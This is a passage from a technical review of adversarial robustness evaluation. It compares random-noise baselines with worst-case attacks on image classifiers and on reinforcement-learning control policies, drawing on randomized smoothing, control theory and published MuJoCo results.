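The typical length of the noise is σ√d, so it grows with the number of input values, d. With σ = 0.1 and three input values, the length is about 0.17, which is less than the distance to the boundary. With the 3,072 values of a small colour image, it is about 5.5, or 24 times that distance. A model can therefore be right on 99% of inputs with large random changes and still fail under a change toward the boundary that is a twenty-fourth as long.

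Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks that classify small colour images (CIFAR-10) and photographs (ImageNet). The networks were trained normally, on noisy images or, for CIFAR-10 only, adversarially. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, that error was about as far away as a flat boundary would predict from the noise level, so a strangely shaped boundary was not needed to explain the adversarial examples.

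The formula can still mislead on a particular image. With noise of σ = 0.08, one network classified a photograph of a panda as "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws, which implies an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, but an attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the estimated distance.

If the boundary isn't flat, the error rate under noise doesn't determine the distance to the nearest error. The region of errors might include a spike that reaches almost to the original image but is so thin that random draws would practically never hit it. Or a model might err only outside a sphere of radius 5.7 around an image with 3,072 values. Noise at σ = 0.1 would again produce about 1% errors, but the nearest error would be 5.7 away instead of 0.23, as it was with a flat boundary.

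The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that holds for every model, but it applies to noisy copies of an image, not to the image itself. If a model misclassifies a fraction μ of the copies under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the median distance from a copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within about 0.23 of an error. An attacker who may start from a noisy copy therefore usually needs only a small further change to cause an error.

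Ford and colleagues also suggest noise as an easy check on defences. They tested several published image defences that Athalye and colleagues had shown only masked gradients, and none reduced errors under Gaussian noise. The check can raise false alarms, though. An adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits resisted small attacks better than an ordinary one, but under noise at σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary one. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the model departing from the linear picture, probably by learning to round pixels towards black or white. A defence that doesn't help against noise deserves suspicion, but it may still work against small attacks.

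### What noise can certify

Random noise can yield a guarantee against attacks if the evaluator is willing to change the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g. For each input, g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise perturbs that input. Suppose f returns the top label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

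$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer of g.

With two labels, this simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If f is right in 99% of draws at σ = 0.1, R is about 0.23, which matches the earlier estimate for f. That estimate relied on a flat boundary, but R is a guaranteed minimum for g whatever the shape of the boundary.

The proof for two labels goes as follows:

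1. An attacker moves the input by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. Many classifiers could have returned the top label with probability p_A before the move. The one whose probability drops most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
3. Even that classifier still returns the top label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the move.
4. This probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so g keeps its answer.

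Cohen and colleagues also show that, given only the two probabilities, no larger radius would be safe for every f.

The guarantee doesn't extend to f, which may have an adversarial example right next to the input. It also depends on probabilities that the evaluator has to estimate by sampling, so it holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If all of 100,000 draws return the same label, the evaluator can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. A much larger radius requires far more draws or more noise, and more noise makes the images harder to classify.

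On ImageNet, smoothing with σ = 0.25 gave 67% ordinary accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, ordinary accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%.

These radii are small for an attack that may change every pixel. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by ε gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 388ε. A certified radius of 1 therefore covers such attacks only up to an ε of 0.0026, which is less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that noise of equal strength in every direction certifies only ℓ2 balls, and describes extensions to other shapes.

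Still, smoothing supplies an upper bound on worst-case harm, which an ordinary random baseline on the unmodified f does not.

### When a few random draws come close

The gap between random and worst-case perturbations can be much smaller when the perturbation has only a few adjustable quantities. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. The attacker chooses only three numbers, an angle and two shifts, even if the image has thousands of pixels. For a linear score in three variables, √(3d) is 3, and the most harmful of ten uniform draws typically produces about half the worst-case change in the score. With 28,224 variables, it would produce about 0.5% of the worst-case change.

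Three numbers are also few enough to search almost exhaustively. Engstrom and colleagues tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per image. They compared this grid search with one random draw, the worst of ten random draws, and 200 steps of gradient search. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers after standard training.

| Images | Unperturbed | One random draw | Worst of ten draws | Gradient search | Grid |
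|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| Small colour images (CIFAR-10) | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, ten random draws caused most of the accuracy loss that the grid search caused. They came less close on ImageNet, and on the digits they left accuracy at 73%, compared with 26% for the grid. Having few variables helps random search, but its success also depends on what share of the permitted changes is harmful. If 20% of the rotations and shifts fool the classifier on an image, ten draws will include at least one of them 89% of the time. If only 1% do, the chance is about 10%. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a small share of harmful transformations, while a substantial minority were misclassified under at least a fifth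 of the transformations in the grid.

Gradient search did worse than ten random draws on all three datasets, and about as well as a single draw on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. By the previous section's reasoning about failed attacks, this points to a fault in the attack. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and shift and found many low peaks and flat stretches, where gradient search gets stuck. The problem came from the shape of the loss itself rather than from a defence masking the gradients.

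Even with three variables, an average over random draws can hide a serious weakness. When Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to the CIFAR-10 training data, accuracy was 90.0% on unperturbed images and 90.9% after one random transformation, but only 58.9% under the worst-case grid search. Random tests can miss such a drop, yet *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) points out that researchers had mostly used them to evaluate networks designed to be insensitive to rotation.

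### Pushes that accumulate over time

A policy faces perturbations at every time step, and these can cancel or accumulate over time just as they do across inputs. A simple feedback loop illustrates this:

$$x(t+1)=0.9\,x(t)+w(t),\qquad |w(t)|\le\varepsilon.$$

Here x is the system's error, such as how far a robot leans from upright. The push w is the effect of a wrong action taken after a misread sensor. Without a push, the error shrinks by 10% per step.

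A constant push of ε drives the error towards ε/(1 − 0.9) = 10ε. Fresh uniform noise at each step has variance ε²/3, so the error settles to a variance of (ε²/3)/(1 − 0.81), or a standard deviation of about 1.3ε. If the evaluator instead draws a single random push from the same range and holds it throughout, the error settles at ten times that push, with a standard deviation over many runs of 10ε/√3, or about 5.8ε. The two random schemes differ only in whether the push changes from step to step.

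The loop's current error is also a weighted sum, in which past pushes have weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The formula gives an effective number of inputs of 19, so the ratio of the worst case to fresh noise is √(3 × 19), about 7.5. If 11 sensor errors entered such a loop with equal weight, the effective number would be 11 × 19 = 209, and the ratio would rise from 5.7 to 25. If each sensor instead had one random error held for the whole run, the ratio would return to 5.7, because the errors would still cancel across sensors but not over time.

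If the loop multiplies the error by −0.9 instead of 0.9, the system overshoots to the other side at every step, so the most damaging push also changes direction at every step instead of being held in one direction. The table gives the size of the error after many steps, with standard deviations for the random pushes.

| Push | Loop with 0.9 | Loop with −0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at ε | 10ε | 0.53ε |
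| Alternating between ε and −ε | 0.53ε | 10ε |
| Fresh uniform noise | 1.3ε | 1.3ε |
| One random push, held | 5.8ε | 0.30ε |

Noise drawn independently at each step has the same effect on both loops, and does far less harm than the worst-case perturbation for each. An evaluator who doesn't know how a system responds should try random perturbations that vary at several speeds. Finding out how much this matters for simulated robots would require measuring their returns.

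### Average and worst-case gain in control theory

Control engineers have long measured these two effects separately. The H2 norm of a loop is the standard deviation of its output when the input is noise drawn independently at each step with a standard deviation of 1. For either loop above, it is 1/√0.19, or about 2.3. Multiplying this by the noise's standard deviation of ε/√3 gives the 1.3ε in the table. The H-infinity norm is the largest factor by which the loop amplifies any steady oscillation, counting a constant push as an oscillation with zero frequency. It is 10 for both loops, reached by a constant push in one and an alternating push in the other.

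Noise drawn fresh at each step contains all frequencies equally, so the H2 norm averages over them, while the H-infinity norm takes the peak. Strictly, when the push at each step is limited in size, the worst-case effect is given by the sum of the absolute weights on past pushes. That sum also equals 10 in these loops, but it can exceed the H-infinity norm in others.

A controller with the best possible average performance under noise can still be fragile. Doyle (1978) proved this for linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*. An LQG controller minimises an average cost under random disturbances and estimates the system's state from noisy measurements. Engineers already knew that similar controllers with access to the full state had guaranteed safety margins, including a factor of two in gain, which is the strength with which commands act on the system.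 Doyle showed that LQG controllers have no such guarantee.

His counterexample has two state variables, one command and one measurement. The controller assumes a gain of 1, while the true gain is m. The system becomes unstable once m reaches

$$1+\frac{1}{\left(2+\sqrt{4+q}\right)\left(2+\sqrt{4+s}\right)},$$

where q is the weight of state errors in the cost and s is the intensity of the random disturbances. With q = s = 1, a gain 5.6% too high is enough. With both at 100, 0.7% is enough, and larger values make the tolerance as small as one likes.

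The gain error changes the system itself, not a sensor reading, so the example isn't an observation attack. But like the harmful pushes above, its effect follows the system's motion in a way that fresh noise doesn't, because a wrong gain adds a push proportional to the controller's own command at every step. Doyle's result rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't imply that every LQG controller is fragile. He concludes that designers have to test the margins of each one.

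### Perturbations with a limited rate of change

Research on policies has begun to treat change over time as part of the perturbation set. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, limit both the size of a perturbation p_t and how much it may change between steps:

$$\|p_t\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\varepsilon.$$

Real disturbances tend to persist. For example, a wind from one side rarely reverses a fraction of a second later. This is the motivation for limiting how much a perturbation can change between consecutive steps, in addition to limiting its size to ε. The limit on change is usually set to ε/5, so a perturbation needs at least ten steps to swing from one extreme to the other. If the limit on change is 2ε or more, it has no effect, and the perturbation set is the usual one.

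Liang and colleagues trained attackers against policies for five simulated robots. One policy had been trained to withstand worst-case perturbations under the usual limit. It kept its basic balance under the usual attack but tended to fall to one side under the temporally coupled one. They suggest that a consistent push in one direction is harder to counter than pushes that alternate between left and right, as in the loop with 0.9.

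The attack also became less effective against this kind of policy as Liang and colleagues relaxed the limit on change. Relaxing a limit only adds perturbations to the set, so the worst-case harm can't have fallen. The attacker with more freedom could have used the same slow pushes but evidently failed to find them. Liang and colleagues similarly explain that a smaller set makes the search easier if it still contains the best attack. Their result therefore shows a weakness in the usual attack as well as in the policy.

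A random control for a coupled attack has to drift as slowly as the attack does. Uniform noise drawn afresh at each step usually changes too quickly. For a single sensor whose perturbation can change by at most ε/5 between steps, only 19% of successive pairs of draws are close enough to satisfy this limit. Even slowly drifting noise may do less damage than an attack. Liang and colleagues report that a trained attacker on the robot's actions did more damage than Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, a random process in which each value stays close to the last.

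## Random baselines for continuous control

In continuous control, a policy's actions are real numbers, such as the torques on a robot's joints. Most robustness research on such policies uses a few bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper and Humanoid from the previous section, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and the four-legged Ant. Each observation is a list of readings such as joint angles and velocities, and the reward comes mainly from moving forward. A random baseline for these tasks takes very little compute to run, but building one involves half a dozen choices, and published results differ enough that those choices are worth explaining.

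### Building the baseline

The evaluator starts with the channel, the point where the perturbation enters the loop between policy and world. On the observation channel, the policy acts on a false reading while the world evolves from its true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that hits a wall because its GPS position is slightly off. On the action channel, the motors receive a different command from the one the policy sent. On the dynamics channel, the body or its surroundings change, for example through extra mass or less friction. The random control has to use the same channel as the attack, since a policy that tolerates bad readings may still fail with weak motors.

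Sensors come in different units, so the next step is to scale each one by its usual spread. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of sensor i over ordinary runs, the change to that sensor is

$$\delta_i=\sigma_i u_i,\qquad |u_i|\le\varepsilon .$$

With ε = 0.075, a joint angle that usually varies by 0.2 radians may be off by 0.015 radians, and a velocity that varies by 2 metres per second may be off by 0.15. The evaluator should compute these spreads once, from clean runs, and keep them fixed, because recomputing them from noisy runs would inflate them and so increase the noise. A weakness of this scaling is that a sensor whose reading hardly changes in normal use gets almost no allowance, although its real errors may be as large as any other sensor's.

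Zhang and colleagues set ε to 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid, and 0.2 for Ant. For Reacher, a simple robot arm, they used 1.5, so every reading could be wrong by up to one and a half times its usual spread. Random noise of that size could plausibly do serious harm too.

Limiting the perturbation on each sensor does not determine its distribution. The table compares three distributions for Hopper at ε = 0.075, giving root-mean-square perturbation sizes in scaled units.

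| Distribution | Change to one sensor | Length over all 11 sensors | Draws inside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −ε and ε | 0.043 | 0.144 | 100% |
| Corners: every sensor moves by ε, with a random sign | 0.075 | 0.249 | 100% |
| Gaussian with the same length as the corners | 0.075 | 0.249 | 1.5% |

An attack that uses its full allowance on every sensor ends at a corner of the box, as the fast gradient sign method always does. Noise drawn from the corners is therefore the closest match, while uniform noise is only 58% as long. Gaussian noise suits a limit on total length better than a limit on each sensor. Here 98.5% of Gaussian draws exceed the limit on at least one sensor, and clipping them makes them shorter than the attack.

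The evaluator also decides how long each draw lasts. One draw held for a whole episode can do far more harm to a slow-responding system than noise redrawn at every step, as the feedback loop in the previous section showed. Walker2d's policy acts about 125 times a second, and few real sensor faults come and go that fast. Running both the held and the redrawn versions takes little compute.

Clipping actions to physical limits can weaken random noise much more than it weakens an attack. Suppose a motor accepts commands between −1 and 1, and the policy already sends 1. Uniform noise between −ε and ε can then only lower the command. Half of the draws have no effect, and the average change is −ε/4 instead of zero. Clipping does not weaken an attack that lowers the command. This difference is a reason to record the size of both the noise and the attack after clipping.

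The evaluator then runs the same trained policy from the same starting states without perturbations, with random perturbations, and under attack. The random perturbations should come from their own random-number generator, so that drawing them doesn't alter other random events in the simulator. Comparing returns episode by episode removes some of the variation caused by the starting states, but the benefit is limited because even a small perturbation soon changes a walking robot's path.

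The mean return over episodes doesn't fully describe the outcome. A mean of half the clean return could come from a robot that always walks at half speed, or from one that walks perfectly in half the episodes and falls immediately in the rest. The share of episodes with returns below some threshold distinguishes these cases. Robustness can also differ a lot between agents trained with identical settings, so Zhang and colleagues trained both the ordinary and the defended agent at least 15 times for one training algorithm.

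### The attacks next to the noise

A random return means little until the reader knows how good the competing attacks are. An attack published by Pattanaik and colleagues in 2018 uses a critic, Q(s, a), which is a network that estimates the return to come after action a in state s. In the corrected form that Zhang and colleagues give, the attack starts from the true state s⁰ and repeats the step

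$$s^{k+1}=s^k-\eta\,\mathrm{proj}\big[\nabla_{s^k}\,Q\big(s^0,\pi(s^k)\big)\big],$$

where π(sᵏ) is the policy's action on receiving the reading sᵏ, η is the step size, and the projection keeps the result inside the perturbation set. Each step changes the reading so that the resulting action looks worse in the true state. The original version evaluated the action in the false state, and Zhang and colleagues found the correction more successful.

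The attack depends entirely on its critic. Many of the policies below were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only V(s), the value of a state. Against those policies, the attack searches for a reading with a low V. This is a poor substitute for a critic that scores actions, because a reading that describes a bad situation may still lead the policy to a sensible action.

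Zhang and colleagues designed two attacks that don't need the critic from training. The maximal-action-difference attack (MAD) looks for the false reading ŝ that changes the action most:

$$\max_{\hat s}\;\big(\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\big).$$

Σ is the covariance of the policy's random variation in actions, so a change in action counts for more in joints that the policy controls precisely. The gradient of this expression is zero at ŝ = s, so the search adds random noise to its gradient steps to move away from that point. MAD's main limitation is that a large change in action isn't necessarily harmful.

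The robust Sarsa attack (RS) trains a new critic for the finished policy, using records of the policy's own runs. Training penalises large changes in Q caused by small changes in the action, because a critic with such changes gives the attack misleading directions. The attack then follows the new critic as described above.

A year later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, treated the attack as a control problem. When the policy is fixed, it and the simulator together form an environment in which a second agent, the adversary, can act. The adversary sees the true state, chooses a perturbation, and earns −r whenever the policy earns a reward r. The best possible adversary achieves the worst-case harm. A trained adversary only approximates it, so the harm it causes is still a lower bound on the worst case,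 but it can plan ahead, for instance by giving up a little reward now to cause a fall later.

The 2021 paper shows why planning matters in a small grid world where the policy is an exact lookup table rather than a neural network. At each step the adversary may report a neighbouring square in place of the true one, which is enough to send the agent into a trap repeatedly. There are only four neighbours to choose from at each step, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially over an episode. Random choices would produce an attack that needed one particular neighbour at each of ten steps only about once in a million tries.

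### Hopper worked through

The 2021 experiment on Hopper perturbed all 11 scaled readings by at most 0.075 and measured the return over 50 episodes for each kind of perturbation. The random control was uniform noise. The harm from noise can be expressed as a share of the harm from an attack:

$$\text{noise share}=\frac{R_{\text{clean}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{clean}}-R_{\text{attack}}} .$$

The table applies this formula to an ordinary PPO policy. Snooping is an older attack that works without access to the policy's internals.

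| Perturbation | Mean return (standard deviation) | Lost return | Noise share of that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 (521) | – | – |
| Snooping attack | 2,234 (1,103) | 933 | 114% |
| Uniform noise | 2,101 (793) | 1,066 | – |
| Critic attack | 1,464 (523) | 1,703 | 63% |
| MAD | 1,410 (655) | 1,757 | 61% |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 (238) | 2,373 | 45% |
| Learned adversary | 636 (9) | 2,531 | 42% |

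Noise alone reduced the policy's return by a third. That is 42% of the damage done by the strongest attack, and the choice of perturbation accounts for the other 58%. An evaluator who had run only the critic attack would have put the noise share at 63%. A stronger attack can only lower the noise share, so 42% is an estimate of the most that this kind of noise could contribute to the true worst-case damage. Corner noise would probably account for more, because its perturbation vectors are longer.

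With fifty episodes, the return lost to noise has a standard error of about 134 points, which puts the noise share somewhere between 32% and 53%. The two strongest attacks also had an advantage, because the table gives the lowest return each achieved over many settings.

The spread of returns is as informative as the means. The standard deviation was 9 points under the learned adversary, so nearly every episode went wrong to the same extent. Under noise it was 793, so some episodes must have gone far better than others. Whether that result is acceptable depends on whether the user can tolerate an occasional fall, which can't be judged from the mean alone.

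### Two random columns that disagree

The 2020 paper reports a return of 2,915 under random noise, rather than 2,101, for the same task and ε and a clean return within one point. Its strongest attack reduced the return to 734, so the drop under random noise was 10% of the drop under that attack.

The 814-point gap is more than five standard errors, so chance can't explain it. Robust Sarsa gave almost the same result in both papers, 779 and 794, so the undefended policy was probably the same or very similar. The gap most likely comes from a difference in the random control, such as its distribution or how long each draw lasted.

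The results for a defended policy complicate this explanation. Zhang and colleagues' defence, SA-PPO, penalises the policy during training if its action changes when the observation moves within the perturbation set. The defended Hopper policy has nearly the same clean return in both papers (3,704 and 3,705), but its return under noise is 3,709 in the 2020 paper and 2,710 in the 2021 paper. Its return under the MAD attack also fell, from 3,443 to 2,652, which a change in the random control can't explain.

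The 2021 figures for the defended Walker2d are also odd because its return is higher with noise (4,867) than without it (4,487), a gain of 37 standard errors. Noise does sometimes help a policy, but the clean and perturbed runs may instead have used different trained copies or different settings, and the returns alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The 2020 and 2021 figures support different conclusions about the defence. In the 2020 figures, SA-PPO removed all of the harm that noise did to Hopper, while in the 2021 figures it reduced the loss only from 1,066 to 995. Both papers concentrate on strong attacks, and the defence clearly helped against those. But to judge how it copes with ordinary sensor error, a reader would need correct figures in the random column and an exact description of how the noise was made.

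### How the noise share varies between tasks

The next table gives the noise share for undefended PPO policies in both papers, against the strongest attack in each.

| Task and ε | Year | Clean | Noise | Strongest attack | Noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 2020 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 10% |
| Hopper, 0.075 | 2021 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 | 42% |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 2020 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 4% |
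| Walker2d, 0.05 | 2021 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 | 43% |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 2021 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 | 21% |
| Ant, 0.15 | 2021 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 | 6% |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 2020 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | none |

In the 2021 results, the share is smallest for Ant, which has 111 readings, while the others have 17 or fewer. In the 2020 results, noise did not harm Humanoid, which has 376 readings. These results fit the argument that random changes to many inputs cancel out, but they are weak evidence because the tasks also differ in ε and in how easily the body falls, and the two papers disagree where they overlap.

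Humanoid seems to have done better with noise than without. Its clean returns had a standard deviation of 1,074, compared with 87 under noise. If 44 or 45 of the 50 clean episodes returned about 5,650 and the other five or six ended early at about 2,200, that would produce both the clean mean and its spread. In that case, the noise did not affect normal walking, and a few falls account for the whole difference, which could easily be chance. The individual returns would show whether this happened.

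Robust Sarsa could make Ant and HalfCheetah stop moving, which leaves a small positive return. The learned adversary made them go backwards, which gives a negative return. Losses can then exceed 100% of the clean return, as HalfCheetah's 109% loss did, which makes the percentages awkward. The noise share avoids this problem by comparing one loss with another.

Some of the attacks were not clearly more harmful than random noise. On Walker2d in the 2021 paper, the return was 3,007 under uniform noise, 2,869 under MAD and 2,786 under snooping. With 50 episodes each, neither attack differs clearly from noise. The return under the critic attack was 3,424, so it was if anything less harmful than noise. The critic attack beat noise convincingly on only one of the four tasks, Hopper. Surviving it on the other three therefore shows very little about a policy's robustness, for the reasons an earlier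 section gives about failed attacks.

The 2020 Walker2d results show the same pattern more starkly. The policy's return was 4,480 under random noise, 4,469 under MAD and 914 under robust Sarsa. An evaluator using only MAD would have reported that the policy was robust, with a noise share of 93%. For the same policy and noise, robust Sarsa removes four-fifths of the return and the noise share is 4%.

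The random column can also change which policy looks best. In the 2021 paper's HalfCheetah results, SA-PPO was steady, returning 3,632 on clean readings, 3,619 with noise and 3,028 under the strongest attack. The ordinary policy collapsed under attack but still averaged 5,486 with noise, far more than SA-PPO returned on clean readings. Without an attacker, the ordinary policy is better on average, although its returns vary much more. The paper also tests improved defences, one of which returned 6,157 on clean readings and 4,806 under the worst of six perturbations, so a sacrifice this large isn't inevitable. The paper's summary gives only the clean and lowest returns for these defences, which is enough to rank them under attack but not to compute a noise share.

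Very weak policies can look immune to noise. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained a Hopper policy with the critic attack switched on at every step. It returned 6.1 both on clean readings and with noise. Noise can barely lower the return of a robot that already falls over immediately, so a table of percentage losses should always include the returns themselves.

### Choosing among random draws

A single random draw and a full gradient attack differ in many ways. In a useful intermediate attack, the attacker draws a batch of random candidates and keeps the one that a value function scores as most harmful. The candidates come from the same distribution as the single random draw, so any extra harm must come from the selection.

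Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, ran this comparison in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns only from a fixed set of recorded data. They tested three methods, each of which trains a group of critics, on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, with ε from 0 to 0.3. The random control drew one perturbation uniformly from the box. The selecting attacks drew 50 and kept either the one that changed the action most or the one with the lowest average score from the critics. A stronger version started from 20 random points and took ten gradient steps from each.

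Yang and colleagues report that random noise wasn't effective against these policies and that the gradient version did more damage than picking from 50 draws. They present the results as curves averaged over four training runs. Their finding differs from the 2021 Hopper result, where noise a quarter as large as the maximum Yang and colleagues used reduced the return by a third. The group of critics may have produced smoother policies, but the training data and algorithms also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

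The linear score from the previous section shows roughly how much selection can achieve. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. With uniform noise on 17 readings, the worst case is about 7.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 50 draws gets 31% of the way there. With Humanoid's 376 readings, it gets only 7%. A single draw pushes in the harmful direction only half the time, so its effect averages out to zero. Using the critics to select a draw at every step also makes the pushes consistently harmful over time. A modest number of draws can therefore turn ineffective noise into an effective attack on a policy with few sensors, even though the random control could have drawn any of the same perturbations.

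### One perturbation for every step

Some attacks must run in the time between a policy's actions. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues (2021) computed a single perturbation from a recorded episode, then added it to every later observation. For Walker2d, the attack took about nine seconds to prepare and 0.00003 seconds per step to run, well under the 0.008 seconds between actions.

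They tested PPO policies for Walker2d and Humanoid that Zhang and colleagues released with their 2020 paper. They plotted the average return over 50 episodes under random noise and four attacks, with ε up to 0.2. The fast gradient sign method did the most harm on Humanoid. On Walker2d, the precomputed perturbation did more harm at ε = 0.12 and above, even though it doesn't change in response to what the robot does.

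All four attacks aimed to lower V, the value of the reported state. Tekgul and colleagues note that such attacks need an ε of about 0.2 to fool the policies effectively, whereas Robust Sarsa cut Walker2d's return from 4,620 to 914 at a quarter of that size. At small ε, noise and the V-based attacks would therefore differ little in effect, but only because the attacks were weak. In their Atari experiments, random noise caused no significant drop in score, while every attack at ε = 0.01 wiped out the score in nearly every combination of game and training algorithm.

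An attack that applies a constant perturbation should be compared with a random perturbation that is also constant. This baseline draws one random corner of the perturbation box at the start of an episode and adds it at every step. Noise redrawn at each step would differ from the attack in persistence as well as direction, so some of the attack's apparent advantage would come from persistence. Evaluators should repeat the constant baseline with many draws, because one draw may be harmless and another disastrous.

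### Perturbing the actions

In *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) compared perturbations of observations with perturbations of actions. They trained policies with five algorithms on five MuJoCo tasks and averaged the results over six random seeds with 100 episodes each. Each of their simple perturbations combines a channel (observation or action), a rule that sets the size, and a direction. The size is random, limited by the range of possible actions, or limited by the action the policy took. They ran each perturbation at 25%, 50%, 100% and 200% of the limit.

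For direction there are four rules:

- Add to each number in the direction of its own sign, making it larger.
- Push each number against its own sign.
- Draw one random sign per step and apply it to every number.
- Draw a separate random sign for every number at every step.

Only the rules with random signs give a random baseline in the strict sense. The others use the policy's output when they perturb actions, and they amount to something quite systematic. Suppose the perturbation opposes the action a and its size is a fraction b of the action's own size. The motors then receive

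$$a'=(1-b)\,a .$$

The rule subtracts a fixed percentage of the policy's command to each motor. At 25%, every command is a quarter weaker. At 100%, the motors get no command, and at 200% they get the reverse of the original. The rule needs no gradients or search, but reversing a robot's controls is hardly noise. At small percentages, the perturbation resembles the gain error that Doyle used to destabilize an optimal controller.

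Liu and colleagues expect the random rule with separate signs to be more disruptive than the one with a shared sign, but in the linear score this depends on the weights. A shared sign moves all the inputs together, like the off-centre noise in Pong. If all the weights are equal and positive, it produces the largest possible shift, half the time in the harmful direction. If half of them are negative but equal in size, it produces no shift. Separate signs typically produce the same moderate shift in both cases. A shared sign uses only two corners of the box, so the result depends heavily on whether the policy happens to be sensitive there.

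Liu and colleagues also ran three gradient attacks. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent perturbed the observations. Projected gradient descent used 25 steps because more made no noticeable difference. The third attack, myopic action space (MAS), perturbed the actions and considered only the current step. The gradient of the reward, which MAS would ideally follow, is often unavailable, so it uses the policy's action probabilities or value function instead.

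On HalfCheetah, all of the simple perturbation strategies, including those with random signs, lowered the reward across the algorithms. Noise this large is evidently harmful by itself, which isn't surprising at budgets of up to 200%. These experiments therefore belong in the top row of the earlier table of outcomes, where a successful attack isn't enough to show a directed weakness.

It is harder to tell whether policies are more fragile to bad sensor readings or to bad actions, because the two channels have no common unit. A perturbation of 10% of a motor's range isn't obviously larger or smaller than one of 10% of a sensor's usual spread. Evaluators can get around this with random controls, by finding the size at which random noise lowers the return by, say, 10% on each channel and then running the attack at that size. If the attack lowers the return by 60% on one channel and 15% on the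 other, then choosing the perturbation adversarially instead of at random matters more on the first. This comparison doesn't show which channel is more likely to go wrong in use.

A similar random control is possible for attacks on the robot's dynamics. If an attack may change the robot's mass and friction within some range, the control draws those values at random from the same range. It must redraw them as often as the attack changes them, whether at every step or once per episode.

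### Matching everything except the direction

The best-matched control in this literature is also one of the newest. *Robustness* experiments usually limit each sensor separately, which leaves the noise free to be shorter than the attack. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, limits the total length η instead. Its random control perturbs the observation x to

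$$x'=x+\eta\,\frac{u}{\|u\|_2},$$

where each entry of u is uniform between −1 and 1. Its main attack replaces u with the direction that most lowers a critic's estimate of the return, and divides by the length in the same way. Both perturbations therefore have length η exactly, and only the direction differs. One small flaw is that u favours the diagonals of the box slightly. Drawing its entries from a normal distribution would make all directions equally likely.

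The paper adds an attack that falls between random noise and the main attack. It picks a random target action very close to the one the policy would take, then uses the policy's gradient to move the observation in the direction that brings the action nearer to the target. Because the target is arbitrary, the perturbation changes readings that affect the policy's action but isn't chosen to cause harm. HalfCheetah's policy takes 17 readings and outputs six motor commands, so these perturbations lie in a subspace of at most six dimensions. If this attack did nearly as much harm as the main one, the policy's weakness would be its general sensitivity to changes in its observations. If it did no more harm than random noise, the main attack's damage would depend on pushing the action in a bad direction.

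The experiments start from a HalfCheetah policy trained for 20 million steps, and use 20 episodes per evaluation and three training seeds. The paper plots returns for all three kinds of perturbation with η up to 0.2. These values aren't comparable with ε in the older papers, because η measures the length of the whole perturbation, while ε limits the change to each reading. A perturbation of length 0.15 spread evenly over 17 readings changes each by about 0.036, whereas one that changes every reading by 0.15 has a length of 0.62. The same number therefore describes perturbations that differ in size by a factor of about four, even before any difference in sensor scaling.

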